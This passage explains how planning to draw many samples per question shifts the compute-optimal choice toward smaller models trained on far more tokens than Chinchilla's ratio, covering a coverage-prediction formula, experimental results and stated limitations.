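Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. With the same training compute, a 7-billion-parameter model can train on 14 trillion tokens, or 2,000 per parameter. It can also draw ten samples for the compute that the larger model uses on one. A developer who plans to draw many samples per question should therefore choose a smaller model, and train it for much longer, than if they planned to generate only one answer.

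Roberts and colleagues' second formula predicts coverage directly. It accounts for differences in problem difficulty, because calculating coverage from the average success rate overestimates it. For example, if a model always solves one problem and never solves another, its average success rate is 50%. Calculating from that average gives 99.9% coverage with ten samples, but the true coverage is still 50%. Both formulas put the optimal amount of training per parameter far above Chinchilla's. The team then trained models this way, and they beat Chinchilla-style models at equal inference compute. The advantage remained after further fine-tuning.

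These tests used simple tasks and models with fewer than a billion parameters, so the forecasts for large models extrapolate far beyond the evidence. The forecasts also assume that a checker can always pick out the right sample. The compute count may favour small models because it leaves out attention and memory traffic, and *Kinetics* found that memory traffic is a heavy burden for small models. The result is safest to rely on for short answers that a program can check, and least safe for long chains of thought.
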